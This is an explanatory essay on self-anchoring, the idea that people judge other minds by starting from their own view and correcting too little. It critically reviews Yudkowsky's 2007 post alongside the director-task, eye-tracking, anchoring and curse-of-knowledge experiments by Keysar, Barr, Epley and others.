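# Self-anchoring: judging other minds from your own and correcting too little

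## What the 2007 post claims and where the idea came from

Self-anchoring is the tendency to start from one's own knowledge or point of view when judging what someone else thinks, and then to correct too little. The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Dale Barr used the term in the title of a 2002 book chapter on conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, took up the idea in *Self-Anchoring*, a short October 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

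Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, describes a misunderstanding with his wife when they were newly married and visiting his family for Passover. In a Jerusalem bookstore, she pointed to a table of Haggadahs, the text that families read at the Seder, the ritual meal. "So, the Seder is going to be all in Hebrew?" she asked. "Of course," he replied, and went on looking around. She did not talk to him for a couple of days. They both knew that she didn't know Hebrew, and she had meant that they should buy a copy in English. From his perspective, she was just asking for information. She thought her meaning was too obvious to miss, so she took his answer as rude.

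Yudkowsky's explanation of why this sort of thing happens comes down to three premises:

- People imagine another mind by running their own brain in its place.
- Their own view therefore comes first, and any correction for what the other person knows comes afterwards.
- The correction usually stops short.

Yudkowsky supports the idea that people use their own brain to model others with an argument, not an experiment. You have only one visual cortex, so you must use it to picture what somebody else sees. Since you cannot clear it and load the other person's settings, some of your own affect the picture. He remarks that an AI with fast access to its own memory might be able to build a separate visual cortex for this. The argument is plausible for pictures but less obviously right for beliefs. If a friend missed the announcement that a three o'clock meeting has moved, you can work out that she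 still expects it at three from the rule that people go on believing what they last heard, without pretending to be her. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed over how much everyday mind-reading is simulation and how much is inference from such rules, and Yudkowsky takes the simulation side without arguing for it.

Yudkowsky cites *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), which used what psychologists now call a director task. In this task, a listener moves objects on the instructions of a speaker who cannot see all of them. The listeners' eyes went first to a candle that only they could see. Yudkowsky writes only that the result "seems to suggest" that people compute their own meaning before they adjust.

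The post also claims that people correct too little. If they started from their own view and corrected fully, they would be slow but not wrong, and in Yudkowsky's account the listeners with the candles do go on to find the right one. He supports the step from delay to error with a single sentence, in which he says that "numerous experiments" show that people who adjust usually adjust too little, but he cites none of them there. He also mentions Barr's rival account, contamination, in which people's own knowledge leaks into their judgment without serving as a starting point. He treats the two accounts as different mechanisms with the same outcome.

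### Sally, the candy and the pencils

*Self-Anchoring* opens with young children and the false-belief task. A child sees a box with candy in it, and sees that another person, Sally, has seen it too. Sally leaves, and the experimenter swaps the candy for pencils and closes the box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child what Sally thinks is inside. Children under three say pencils, while children over four say candy.

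The pencils are privileged information, meaning one person knows about them and the other does not, and the younger children answer entirely from what they themselves know. Keysar describes a version in which someone moves the candy to a new hiding place and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. He says children's answers change at around age four, and that researchers have found the same development in China and in isolated cultures without writing.

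One of the first commenters under Yudkowsky's post objected that the task also tests language. The child has to follow a fairly intricate question and answer it in words, and a three-year-old might fail at that while understanding Sally perfectly well. The commenter suggested that a better test would be a game the child could win only by fooling somebody. The same commenter also objected that children who fail to report Sally's outdated belief fail to report their own. Once they have seen the pencils, they do not recall that they had expected candy. If so, they lack a grasp of belief in general, and the task is no evidence of a special difficulty with *other* minds. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that a past self counts as another mind here, since present knowledge obscures its beliefs in the same way. But that reply extends the idea well beyond its original statement.

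The commenter guessed that tests without words would show the same change between ages three and four. But *Do infants understand false beliefs?* recounts that a landmark study in 2005 had already suggested that 15-month-old infants understand that people can hold false beliefs. Psychologists went on to use three main kinds of wordless test, which measure whether infants look longer when a person acts against her own belief, where children look in anticipation of what she will do, and how they behave towards her. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds pass the anticipation test, looking towards the place where a mistaken person is about to reach.

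These results have not held up well. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different wordless measures and could not reproduce the earlier findings for anticipatory looking or for the test based on interaction. Southgate and Csibra then joined a preregistered repeat of their own experiment, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), in which Hernik, Kampis and colleagues showed the original films to 160 toddlers in two places. They concluded that the method does not reliably get toddlers to predict an action, and so cannot show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. Such doubts had become widespread enough that researchers in many laboratories planned a joint study of about 520 toddlers to test the more basic question of whether a toddler's gaze distinguishes a person who knows from one who does not.

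None of this shows that toddlers lack the ability, but it leaves the objection about language open. The spoken version of the task replicates very well, as Doerrenberg and colleagues note, so something does change at around four, but the wordless tests haven't shown how much of that change is due to language. The dispute matters less for self-anchoring than its place at the top of the post suggests. A three-year-old who answers "pencils" makes no correction at all, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about adults who know that Sally missed the swap but whose guesses about what she believes still shift partway towards the pencils.

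### Starting from a number

The idea of an anchor comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), a paper on three rules of thumb that people use when they have to guess. One is anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from an available value and move away from it, usually not far enough. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Anchoring and Adjustment*, which *Self-Anchoring* links to, describes Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of United Nations countries that are in Africa was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25 percent among those who saw it stop at 10.

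The usual explanation is that people adjust away from the anchor until they reach a figure that sounds plausible, and stop there. If anything from 25 to 45 percent sounds plausible to you, you will stop at 45 when you start from 65, and at 25 when you start from 10. When you judge what another person thinks, your own view takes the place of the number on the wheel. On this explanation, you move away from your view in steps, which psychologists call serial adjustment, and stop at the first view that seems plausible for the other person, which will be the one closest to your own.

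The wheel experiment turns out to be poor evidence for this model. A commenter under *Anchoring and Adjustment* pointed out that the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack could explain the result without any adjustment. On their account, asking yourself whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind reasons for a high figure, and those reasons are still in your mind when you estimate. This would also explain why paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. If people had merely stopped adjusting too soon, payment should have led some of them to adjust further.

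The same commenter described cases where people do seem to adjust. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Most Americans think at once of 212°F, know that it is too high for a mountaintop, and adjust downwards. On questions like this, rewards and warnings did move estimates farther from the starting value, as they should if people adjust too little for lack of effort. Epley and Gilovich (2006) remark in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that psychologists had blamed biases on insufficient adjustment for years, but had only recently shown that it happens.

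One's own point of view is much more like the 212 degrees than like the wheel, because it comes to mind by itself and you often know that it is not quite right for the other person. Yudkowsky's "numerous experiments" do exist, but there are fewer than the phrase implies, and they are about boiling points and similar things. Testing whether people treat a friend's beliefs as they treat a boiling point requires separate experiments.

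### What language users "should" do

Keysar and Barr had connected self-anchoring to conversation five years before Yudkowsky did. Their chapter, *Self-Anchoring in Conversation: Why Language Users Do Not Do What They "Should"*, appeared in the collection *Heuristics and Biases*, according to the publication list of Keysar's Multilingualism and Decision-Making Lab at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky cites the group's 2000 paper on the candles but not the chapter. Keysar repeats the question in the chapter's subtitle almost word for word, and answers it at length, in a 2008 text that updates his 2007 article *Communication and miscommunication*.

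The "should" comes from the standard theory of how conversation works. Almost everything people say is ambiguous. "This chocolate is wonderful" can be a statement of fact, an offer, or a request for more. In this theory, people cope by assuming that the other person is cooperating, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. A cooperative speaker gives the right amount of information, which depends on what the listener already knows. If a colleague at the University of Chicago asks Keysar where he lives, "in Chicago" would be true but almost insulting, because the colleague could already assume that.

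On the standard theory, speakers should choose their words to fit the common ground, which is what they and their listeners both know and know that they share, and listeners should interpret the words in light of it. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gives the example of himself and his son on a beach with a conch shell between them. Their situation includes the shell and each person's awareness of that whole situation. Because this awareness is itself part of what they are aware of, each can assume that the other sees the shell, that the other knows he sees it too, and so on indefinitely.

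The bookstore was an easy case by this measure. Keysar's wife knew no Hebrew. This was common ground between them and was enough to settle what she meant, but he did not use it. Keysar holds that this is normal, because people's own perspective takes priority over whatever they know about anyone else's. In his view, taking another person's perspective requires attention and effort, so people do it irregularly and mostly to repair a mistake. If he is right, some misunderstanding is systematic rather than random, and could be predicted.

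Some of his evidence is about habits that look cooperative but may not be. Two people who keep talking about the same plant will settle on a name for it. If they have been calling it a bush and one of them suddenly says "shrub", the other is surprised, as though the speaker had broken an agreement. But listeners also expect the old word from a newcomer who never agreed to it. And they are just as surprised when a speaker who had settled on "bush" with somebody else switches to "shrub", even if the speaker has no idea that they know about the earlier choice. Patients with amnesia settle on shared names in the usual way, although they cannot remember the earlier conversations. Speakers can also keep listeners from misreading a sentence by saying "the woman knew that you..." instead of "the woman knew you...". In an experiment by Victor Ferreira and Gary Dell, whether speakers included "that"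 depended on what came readily to memory, not on whether the listener needed it.

The findings on word choice are good evidence that people can seem considerate without tracking what others know, but weaker evidence that they don't track it. A listener might track what a speaker knows and also expect the speaker to keep using the same word, which is a sensible expectation in any case. Keysar himself accepts that people sometimes consider what the other person knows, and denies only that they do so systematically.

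### A process and the errors it might produce

The illusion of transparency, the curse of knowledge and false consensus appear so often alongside self-anchoring that readers can easily take them for synonyms. Self-anchoring is a claim about how people form a judgment, while the other three terms name kinds of mistaken judgment, whatever produced them.

All of them could have happened in that bookstore. Keysar's wife overestimated how clearly her meaning came across. This is the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's own meaning, thoughts or feelings. If Keysar, who had known the Seder since childhood, had greatly overestimated how much of it a guest without Hebrew could follow, that would have been the curse of knowledge, difficulty in setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person would think. If he had liked the service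 best in Hebrew and therefore overestimated how many of the guests felt the same, that would have been false consensus. It comes from projection, predicting that others think or want what one thinks or wants oneself, when the prediction overestimates how much others agree.

Self-anchoring could cause any of these errors. He might start from his own ease with the text, or his own liking for Hebrew, and adjust too little for the guests. But each error can also happen without self-anchoring. People whose friends all happen to agree with them will overestimate how common their opinions are because their sample is skewed. The wife's mistake may also have another cause. She knew that her husband knew she didn't understand Hebrew, and she relied on him to combine that with her question, as the standard theory recommends. Perhaps she did not start from her own view at all, but reasoned correctly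 from common ground that her husband wasn't using. She would still have been wrong about how well he understood her, so an experiment showing that people overestimate how clear they are does not by itself show that they self-anchor.

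## Whether listeners start from their own view

Finding out where a judgment starts requires observing people while they are still making it. Researchers can do this by tracking eye movements, because people following spoken instructions usually look at an object just before they reach for it, and often look at another candidate first. The director task by Keysar and colleagues, which Yudkowsky cites, relies on this.

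### Three candles and a toy monkey

The listener and the director sat on opposite sides of an upright grid with sixteen slots. The director had a photograph of how the objects in the grid should end up, and told the listener what to move. A few slots had backs, so the director couldn't see into them. The photograph showed those slots as blocked, which made clear that the objects inside were not part of the game. Each listener also played the director for one practice round. The real director was a research assistant with a script, though few listeners guessed this.

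In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles and the director could see only the larger two. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the middle-sized one, but to the listener the words best fitted the smallest, which was in a slot hidden from the director. Because people's eyes wander over a grid anyway, the experimenters put an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey, in that slot for half of the trials. If listeners looked at the slot more when it held a candle, they were presumably considering the candle.

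In the first experiment, the twenty listeners looked at the hidden slot more often when its contents fitted the instruction, an average of 1.01 times per trial compared with 0.65 when they did not. Listeners reached for the hidden object on 23 percent of the trials where it fitted. They stopped themselves on 6 percent of those trials, but on the other 17 percent they picked the object up and moved it. Nobody reached for the monkey or the other hidden objects that did not fit.

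The listeners may have lost track of which slots the director couldn't see, so in the second experiment the hidden slots stayed in the same places throughout, and the forty listeners filled them themselves. They still looked at the hidden object 0.90 times per trial, compared with 0.33 for an irrelevant one, and reached for it or took it on 20 percent of trials. In 2003, Keysar, Lin and Barr had listeners put the object in a bag first, so that it could not catch their eye. Even then, 71 percent tried to move it at least once in four opportunities, according to *The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021).

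The candle experiment is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's third premise than he suggests, because listeners moved the wrong object on about one trial in six.

### The 1,487 milliseconds

The post is less accurate about timing. Yudkowsky gives 1,487 milliseconds as the gap between looking at the hidden object and identifying the right one. That figure, from the second experiment, is the average gap between looking at the hidden object and looking at the target, and listeners typically looked around some more before they decided. In the first experiment, the gap between first looks at the two objects was only 584 milliseconds.

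The comparison with the toy monkey is more useful for estimating how long listeners take to correct for the director's view, which neither gap measures. In the second experiment, a fitting object in the hidden slot delayed the listener's last look before reaching for the target by an average of 1,783 milliseconds, but a few very slow trials raised that average. The median delay was about 700 milliseconds in both experiments.

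Keysar and colleagues also claim less than the post's second premise requires. They write that people "occasionally" use an egocentric heuristic, and by egocentric they mean only that listeners consider objects outside the common ground, not that they ignore common ground while doing so. They say their experiments are compatible with two theories. Listeners might take no account of what the director can see until they need to correct a mistake, which is Yudkowsky's premise. Or they might take some account of it from the start, but not enough to rule out the hidden candle, in which case they never work from their own view alone. In the five seconds before the crucial instruction, listeners were already looking at shared objects more than at hidden ones, which slightly favors the second theory.

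### Fairer comparisons

The smallest candle fitted "the small candle" better than the right answer did, and the same was true of the other hidden objects. A listener who took the director's view seriously might still look at the smallest candle because it fitted the words so well.

Barr, one of the experimenters, acknowledges in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking* that the monkey is also the wrong comparison for testing whether listeners start from their own view. The comparison shows that listeners don't confine themselves to common ground. To show that they *begin* by ignoring it, the experimenters would have needed to include a matching object that the director could see too, and to find that listeners looked at the hidden one just as much.

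Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, dealt with both problems. They asked listeners to put a shape on, say, "the red triangle" when there were two identical red triangles. If the speaker knew about both, listeners were equally likely to look at either. If only the listener knew about one of them, listeners favored the shared triangle from the earliest moments. The private triangle still drew more looks than an unrelated private object would have, so common ground had an early but partial effect.

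However, listeners sometimes have trouble even when the hidden and shared objects match the description equally well. In a study by Shali Wu and Keysar that used such objects, 65 percent of listeners asked the director at least once which one was meant, though the director could see only one of them. Asian participants didn't show this pattern. The difference could lie in where people start or in how thoroughly they correct. We can't tell which from the questions, because listeners ask them after both steps.

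The egocentric account can also be defended against Hanna and colleagues. Two identical triangles make the instruction impossible to follow from the listener's own view, and that oddity might prompt people to think about the speaker when they otherwise wouldn't. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008) therefore used instructions with nothing odd about them in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*.

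Their listeners saw a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and heard "pick up the big duck". People normally call something big when there is a smaller one of the same kind around. If the speaker can see all four objects, "big" could mean the duck or the box, and the listener has to wait for the noun. But if the speaker can't see the small box, they have no reason to call the other box big, and a listener who takes this into account can settle on the duck before hearing "duck". A listener who goes by their own view still sees two pairs and has to wait.

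The sixteen listeners took the speaker's view into account while they were still hearing "big". They favored the duck over the box more when the small box was hidden from the speaker than when everyone could see it, and this difference was absent before the adjective began. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people first interpret words from their own view, although sixteen listeners is a small sample for such a fine measurement.

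### Buckles and buckets

Barr replied, based on three experiments from 2008, that knowing what the speaker can see is different from using that knowledge to understand words. You can measure the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, know that they are equal, and still see one as longer. Similarly, listeners might know that the speaker can't mean a certain object, and look at it less while they wait for the word, but then process the word just as they would without that knowledge.

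To test this, Barr had listeners hear "click on the bucket" while a screen showed a bucket and either a buckle or a stepladder. "Bucket" and "buckle" start with the same sounds, so listeners look at the buckle more than they would at the stepladder. Listeners sometimes believed that the speaker could see the buckle or stepladder, and sometimes that the speaker saw an empty box in its place.

Before the word "bucket" could have had any effect, listeners had about a 20 percent chance of looking at the buckle if they thought it was shared and 5 percent if they thought it was private, so they were clearly anticipating what the speaker might mention. If they had also combined this expectation with the sound of the word, the buckle should have distracted them less when it was private, because a name that starts like "bucket" does little to make an unlikely object more likely. But it distracted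 them just as much. A verb did reduce the distraction: when listeners heard "empty the bucket", the buckle's name mattered less, because a buckle can't be emptied.

Barr then read the gaze data off the published graphs of Hanna and colleagues and found a similar pattern. After Barr removed listeners' initial preference for shared objects from the comparison, the private triangle competed for their attention as much as a shared one for about 600 milliseconds. Critics objected that the listeners in Barr's own experiments heard recordings, so they had no live partner to build common ground with. But these listeners did use common ground to anticipate what the speaker would mention, and the objection doesn't explain why they wouldn't also use it to interpret the word.

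Barr's account does not support Yudkowsky's second premise. Barr rejects the "egocentric first" view that the 2000 experiments had seemed to support, because listeners are sensitive to common ground before the speaker has named anything. On this account, listeners' own knowledge interferes because word recognition is unaffected by who knows what, which is closer to contamination than to anchoring. The account may also be compatible with the duck findings, since common ground could affect how listeners work out which object "big" refers to without affecting how they recognize the word.

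### Weighing two views at once

If people's own view and the speaker's view both have an influence from early on, perhaps listeners combine them. Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson proposed a model of this kind in 2016. In the version that Hawkins and colleagues set out, the listener's estimate that the speaker means a particular object is

*w* × (its probability given what both can see) + (1 − *w*) × (its probability given everything the listener can see)

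The weight *w* ranges from 0, for a listener who ignores the speaker's view, to 1, for a listener who relies only on common ground.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that your own view gives an 80 percent chance that "the small candle" means the smallest candle, which is hidden from the director, and a 20 percent chance that it means the middle one. The director's view gives the middle candle 100 percent. If you weight the director's view at 0.3 and your own at 0.7, the hidden candle gets 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent and the middle one gets 44 percent, so you reach for the wrong candle. With two identical red triangles, one of them hidden, your own view gives each 50 percent. The same weights then give the hidden triangle 0.7 × 50 = 35 percent and the shared one 65 percent, so you choose correctly.

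This would explain why Keysar's listeners seem so much more self-centered than Hanna's. Heller and colleagues had already suggested in 2008 that how well an object fits the description competes with what the listener knows about the speaker's view. If listeners do weigh both views, self-anchoring is also harder to detect than Yudkowsky's post implies. A listener who weighs both views without starting from either ends up somewhere between them, but so does one who starts from their own view and adjusts too little, so the final answer alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

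The model's weakness is that somebody has to choose *w*. Researchers have found that a middle value fits earlier results better than either extreme, but this doesn't explain why people would settle on it.

### Sharing the effort

One explanation, from Hawkins and colleagues, assumes that taking someone else's view requires effort and that a sensible listener makes only as much effort as the conversation seems to need. That depends on how careful the speaker is, so a listener who expects full descriptions can make less effort. In one of their simulations, with a moderate penalty for effort, the best weight for the listener was 0.51.

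On this view, the director in the original task broke an unspoken agreement. A real director, who can see that some slots are blocked, should allow for a hidden second candle and say a bit more. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 83 pairs who played a typed version online. Directors used about 1.3 more words per description when curtains hid part of the grid from them, even when the shape alone would have distinguished the target from the other objects they could see.

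The researchers then repeated the 2003 experiment with 116 pairs. Some directors had to use the original wording at the crucial moments, such as "the tape" when a cassette was in view and a roll of Scotch tape was hidden. Listeners moved the hidden object on 51 percent of these trials, compared with 20 percent when directors could write whatever they liked.

The directors' own descriptions fitted the target much better than the hidden object, so even a listener who ignored the director's view completely would have made fewer mistakes than with scripted instructions. Keysar and colleagues had suggested in 2000 that going by one's own view usually works for this reason. The comparison therefore doesn't show that listeners take a natural partner's view more fully into account, but it does show that an error rate from scripted instructions exaggerates how often going by one's own view fails in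 ordinary conversation.

The results did not support another prediction, that listeners with a scripted director would gradually learn to make more effort and catch up with the others. Errors fell from 43 percent on the first crucial trial to 30 percent on the fourth, but the gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing. Everyone found out when they had made a mistake, so they may just have been getting better at the game.

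Speakers don't reliably account for what their listener can see, either. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) had some speakers point out, before each description, which figures their listener could see. These speakers still mentioned details that made sense only from their own view, as when someone says "the small triangle" because they can see a large one that the listener can't. An unnecessary "small" will rarely mislead anyone, but speakers don't always add such words for the listener's sake.

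### When the two views conflict

In most of these experiments, the director sees only part of what the listener sees. A listener could therefore do well by ignoring the blocked slots, without thinking about what the director believes. Paula Rubio-Fernández raised this problem in 2017, asking whether the director task tests reasoning about other minds or only selective attention. The listeners with the ducks and boxes do not seem to have ignored the hidden slot completely. After hearing the noun, they looked at the small box more often than at an unrelated object in the same place. But they could have been aware of the box without reasoning about the director's beliefs.

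In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025), speaker and listener looked at the same screen, with no blocked slots. After the speaker prepared a description and turned away, one of the pictures changed into another. The speaker now had an outdated belief, like Sally's about the candy, and the listener could not cope by ignoring part of the screen.

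Suppose the screen shows a large bone, a small bone, a large envelope and a raincloud, among other things. The speaker, who has seen only one pair that differs in size, prepares to say "click on the large bone". Then the raincloud turns into a small envelope. From the speaker's view, "large" is enough to identify the bone. From the listener's view, it could now be the bone or the envelope. By changing different pictures, the experimenters could make "large" sufficient from both views, from only one of them, or from neither. These are the average response times in the second of their two experiments, which had 32 listeners:

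| "Large" is enough from | Response time |
|---|---|
| both views | 963 ms |
| neither view | 1,034 ms |
| the speaker's view only | 1,075 ms |
| the listener's view only | 1,088 ms |

Listeners were slower when their view and the speaker's disagreed than when neither view helped. They almost always clicked on the right picture, so the conflict slowed them down rather than making them less accurate. This result did not fit any of three explanations. If listeners started from their own view, they should have been fast whenever that view was enough, and if they went by common ground, they should have been fast whenever the speaker's view was enough. If they weighed the two, their speed should have been somewhere in the middle when only one view helped.

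Barr and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Listeners may notice the conflict and put off guessing until they hear the noun. Or they may be able to use only one view at a time, and be slowed by having to suppress their own before using the speaker's. Yudkowsky's premise could still be partly right under the second explanation, but the experiments can't distinguish it from the first. Either way, listeners must notice that the views differ in a way that matters. That fits an earlier theory from Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, in which people keep separate representations of their own view and their partner's and compare them throughout a conversation.

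The result needs to be replicated, since no existing theory predicted it and it contradicts an earlier experiment by Hanna and colleagues. In that experiment, the experimenter gave the speaker the wrong name for an object, and listeners quickly took that mistake into account when interpreting the speaker's words. But each of the 2025 experiments had six times as many observations as the study with the ducks.

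Where people start may also depend on what they have just been doing. Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025) describe research on judging how things look from another position in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*. People's bias toward their own view disappeared immediately after a trial in which they had taken a different one. This is difficult to explain if the bias comes, as Yudkowsky argues, from having only one visual cortex to picture things with, because people have the same visual cortex on every trial.

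## Why people correct too little and think they are understood

Yudkowsky's third premise is that people correct too little for what others don't know. Researchers can test this by telling someone what a message means and asking them to predict how people who weren't told will interpret it.

In 1995 Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly ran an experiment with "the goose hangs high", an old idiom that hardly anyone still knows. As Yudkowsky recounts in another 2007 post, *Illusion of Transparency*, they told one group that it means the future looks good and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group expected an uninformed listener to guess the meaning it had just learned. Uninformed listeners can't favor both meanings, so at least one group was letting its own knowledge affect its prediction.

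The curse of knowledge also affects people who tap out the rhythm of a song for others to name. They greatly overestimate how many songs their listeners will identify, as Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) note. In 1998 Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec found a similar effect, the illusion of transparency. Liars overestimated how many people would catch them, and people hiding their disgust at a foul drink overestimated how many observers would notice. Gilovich and colleagues suggested that people start from how strongly they feel something and adjust too little for the fact that others can't feel it.

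### Speakers and overhearers

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, compared speakers' guesses with what their listeners understood. A speaker might see a picture of a man running after a cycling woman, and have to say "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" so that the listener knew who was on the bicycle. Although the experimenters had warned them that the sentences were ambiguous, speakers thought they were understood 72 percent of the time, when the true rate was 61 percent.

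In Yudkowsky's account, speakers thought they had succeeded 46 percent of the time when listeners misunderstood, and thought they had failed only 12 percent of the time when listeners understood. A university news story, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reverses the first figure, reporting that listeners misunderstood in 46 percent of the cases where speakers thought they had succeeded. Only Yudkowsky's version fits the overall rates, in which speakers thought they were understood 72 percent of the time and actually were 61 percent of the time. It implies that speakers were wrong in about a quarter of the cases where they thought they had succeeded.

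The second experiment makes the result harder to explain by self-anchoring. Overhearers listened to recordings of the speakers and, like the speakers, knew the intended meaning. They expected listeners to understand 56 percent of the time, which is slightly too low. If knowing the meaning were enough to make it seem obvious, the overhearers should have overestimated too.

According to Schonwlad, Keysar explains this as an illusion of control, like that of people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they choose the numbers. Speakers also overestimated less when intonation couldn't help, as in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses", where the letter could be a character or a piece of mail. They seem to have trusted their delivery too much. You could still call this self-anchoring, since how your voice sounds to you is part of your view, but the anchor would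 then include the experience of speaking as well as knowledge of the meaning. The 56 percent also doesn't prove that the overhearers were unbiased, because people who didn't know the meaning might have guessed lower still.

### Listening to a language you don't know

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) had 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sit back to back. One person in each pair said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as a suspicion that the listener was planning a surprise. Then 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings and chose from the same four meanings in English. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

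| Listeners | Actually understood | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

The speakers corrected for the language barrier by lowering their estimates 20 points for the Americans, more than the real difference of 9 points. They still overestimated how well the Americans understood because they had overestimated how well anyone would. The 50 percent is also hard to interpret because speakers answered yes or no for each phrase, so random answers would average 50 percent too.

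The listeners' estimates are a bigger problem for self-anchoring as a general explanation. The listeners didn't know the intended meaning, so they had no privileged information to correct for, yet they overestimated more than the speakers did.

*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (Ren, Grant and Keysar, 2026) found that listeners are more overconfident when the language is closer to their own. Italians identified the speaker's intention 40 percent of the time in Spanish but thought they had done so 80 percent of the time. In a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu, they did no better than chance, at 26 percent, but thought they were right 54 percent of the time. Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding more for the dialect (by 53 points) than for Spanish (by 45), although they were about equally accurate in both.

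All these listeners saw a translation of each sentence, so their task was to work out what the speaker meant by it. Native Spanish speakers identified the intended meaning in Spanish only 42 percent of the time, hardly more often than the Italians, but thought they were right 89 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that once listeners had settled on one meaning, they didn't take the other three seriously enough. People can fail to question their own answer in this way without comparing what they know with what someone else knows.

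### Adjusting until an answer seems good enough

To show that people adjust too little from their own view, researchers need to show that people adjust at all. Others had proposed this mechanism, but nobody had reported direct evidence for it, so Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) set out to provide it in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*.

If serial adjustment stops at the first plausible answer, anything that makes you more willing to accept an answer should leave you closer to where you started.

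One earlier hint came from a study in which people put on a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture of a singer and guessed how many others in the room could identify him. About three quarters said they had considered another number before answering, and 72 percent of those had considered a higher one. But people can be wrong about how they reached an answer, so the five new experiments were designed to change how far people adjusted.

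The first experiment used answering machine messages. In one, Tom tells his friend Steve that you have to see a certain comedian "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some participants had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but Steve didn't know Tom's opinion. Participants judged either whether Tom meant to be sarcastic or whether Steve would think so, and the experimenters scored yes as 1, maybe as 0 and no as −1.

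Participants' judgments of what Tom meant averaged 0.61 for the negative stories and −0.52 for the positive ones, a gap of 1.13. Their judgments of how Steve would take the message averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. Steve hears the same message in both cases, so the second gap should have been zero. Participants corrected for a little under half of the difference that their own information made.

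The second experiment, with 96 students, varied how long people had to answer. These are the percentages who expected the listener to hear sarcasm:

| | Tom's experience was bad | Tom's experience was good |
|---|---|---|
| Three seconds to answer | 66% | 28% |
| Instructions to take their time | 50% | 45% |

People relied much more on their own information when they were hurried. Hurried participants also took longer to give an answer that differed from their own view (1,013 milliseconds) than one that matched it (820 milliseconds), as expected if moving away from one's own view takes extra steps.

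The unhurried group's five-point gap was not statistically significant. Epley and colleagues suspect that this was because the experimenters had told the group to think carefully, whereas people in earlier experiments had no instructions about pace. That's reasonable, but it means that people who try to correct fully sometimes come close, so the third premise can't be right as a general statement about what people can do.

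Offering a reward also helped. In the third experiment, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. The average estimate was 64.8 percent without an incentive, and 54.4 percent when the most accurate guesser would win a $50 gift certificate. In an earlier test, 50 percent of uninformed tasters had got it right, the rate expected from guessing. That test involved only 32 people, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher. The evidence that the incentive lowered the estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them accurate. But a reward doesn't reduce the effect of a number on a wheel of fortune, so the cola estimates are more like estimates of the boiling point on Everest.

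The fourth experiment is the weakest. Students listened to part of a Queen song played backwards, and some knew in advance to listen for "It's fun to smoke marijuana". They then nodded or shook their heads while estimating how many uninformed people would hear the phrase. Nodding was supposed to make people accept an early answer, and shaking to make them reject it.

Students who had known about the phrase gave higher estimates when nodding (55 percent) than when shaking their heads (44 percent). Those who hadn't known about it gave lower estimates when nodding (16 percent) than when shaking their heads (28 percent). This is the predicted pattern, since the first group should adjust down and the second up. But neither difference was significant on its own, and the combined result was barely significant, with 53 students split into four groups.

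### Where people stop

The fifth experiment tested why the correction stops short. Its 78 participants read ambiguous emails from Tom, again with private information about what he really thought. Some estimated what percentage of 100 readers would take the email as sincere. Others gave the lowest and highest percentages that seemed plausible. These are the averages for people without time pressure:

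| Private information | Plausible range | Midpoint | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's experience was bad | 59–73% | 66% | 61% |
| Tom's experience was good | 64–78% | 71% | 78% |

People's private information changed their answers by 17 points, because they answered near the end of the range closest to their own reading. If they had answered with the middle of the range, it would have changed them by only 5. Someone who knows that Tom was being sarcastic starts near zero percent, moves up, and stops at around 60, where the estimate becomes plausible. Someone who knows he was sincere starts near 100, moves down, and stops at around 78.

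Epley and colleagues argue that this rules out the idea that people weigh both views at once, though that idea could explain many of the director task results. If people gave too much weight to their own view, the same weights should shift the ends of the range along with the answer, leaving the answer near the middle.

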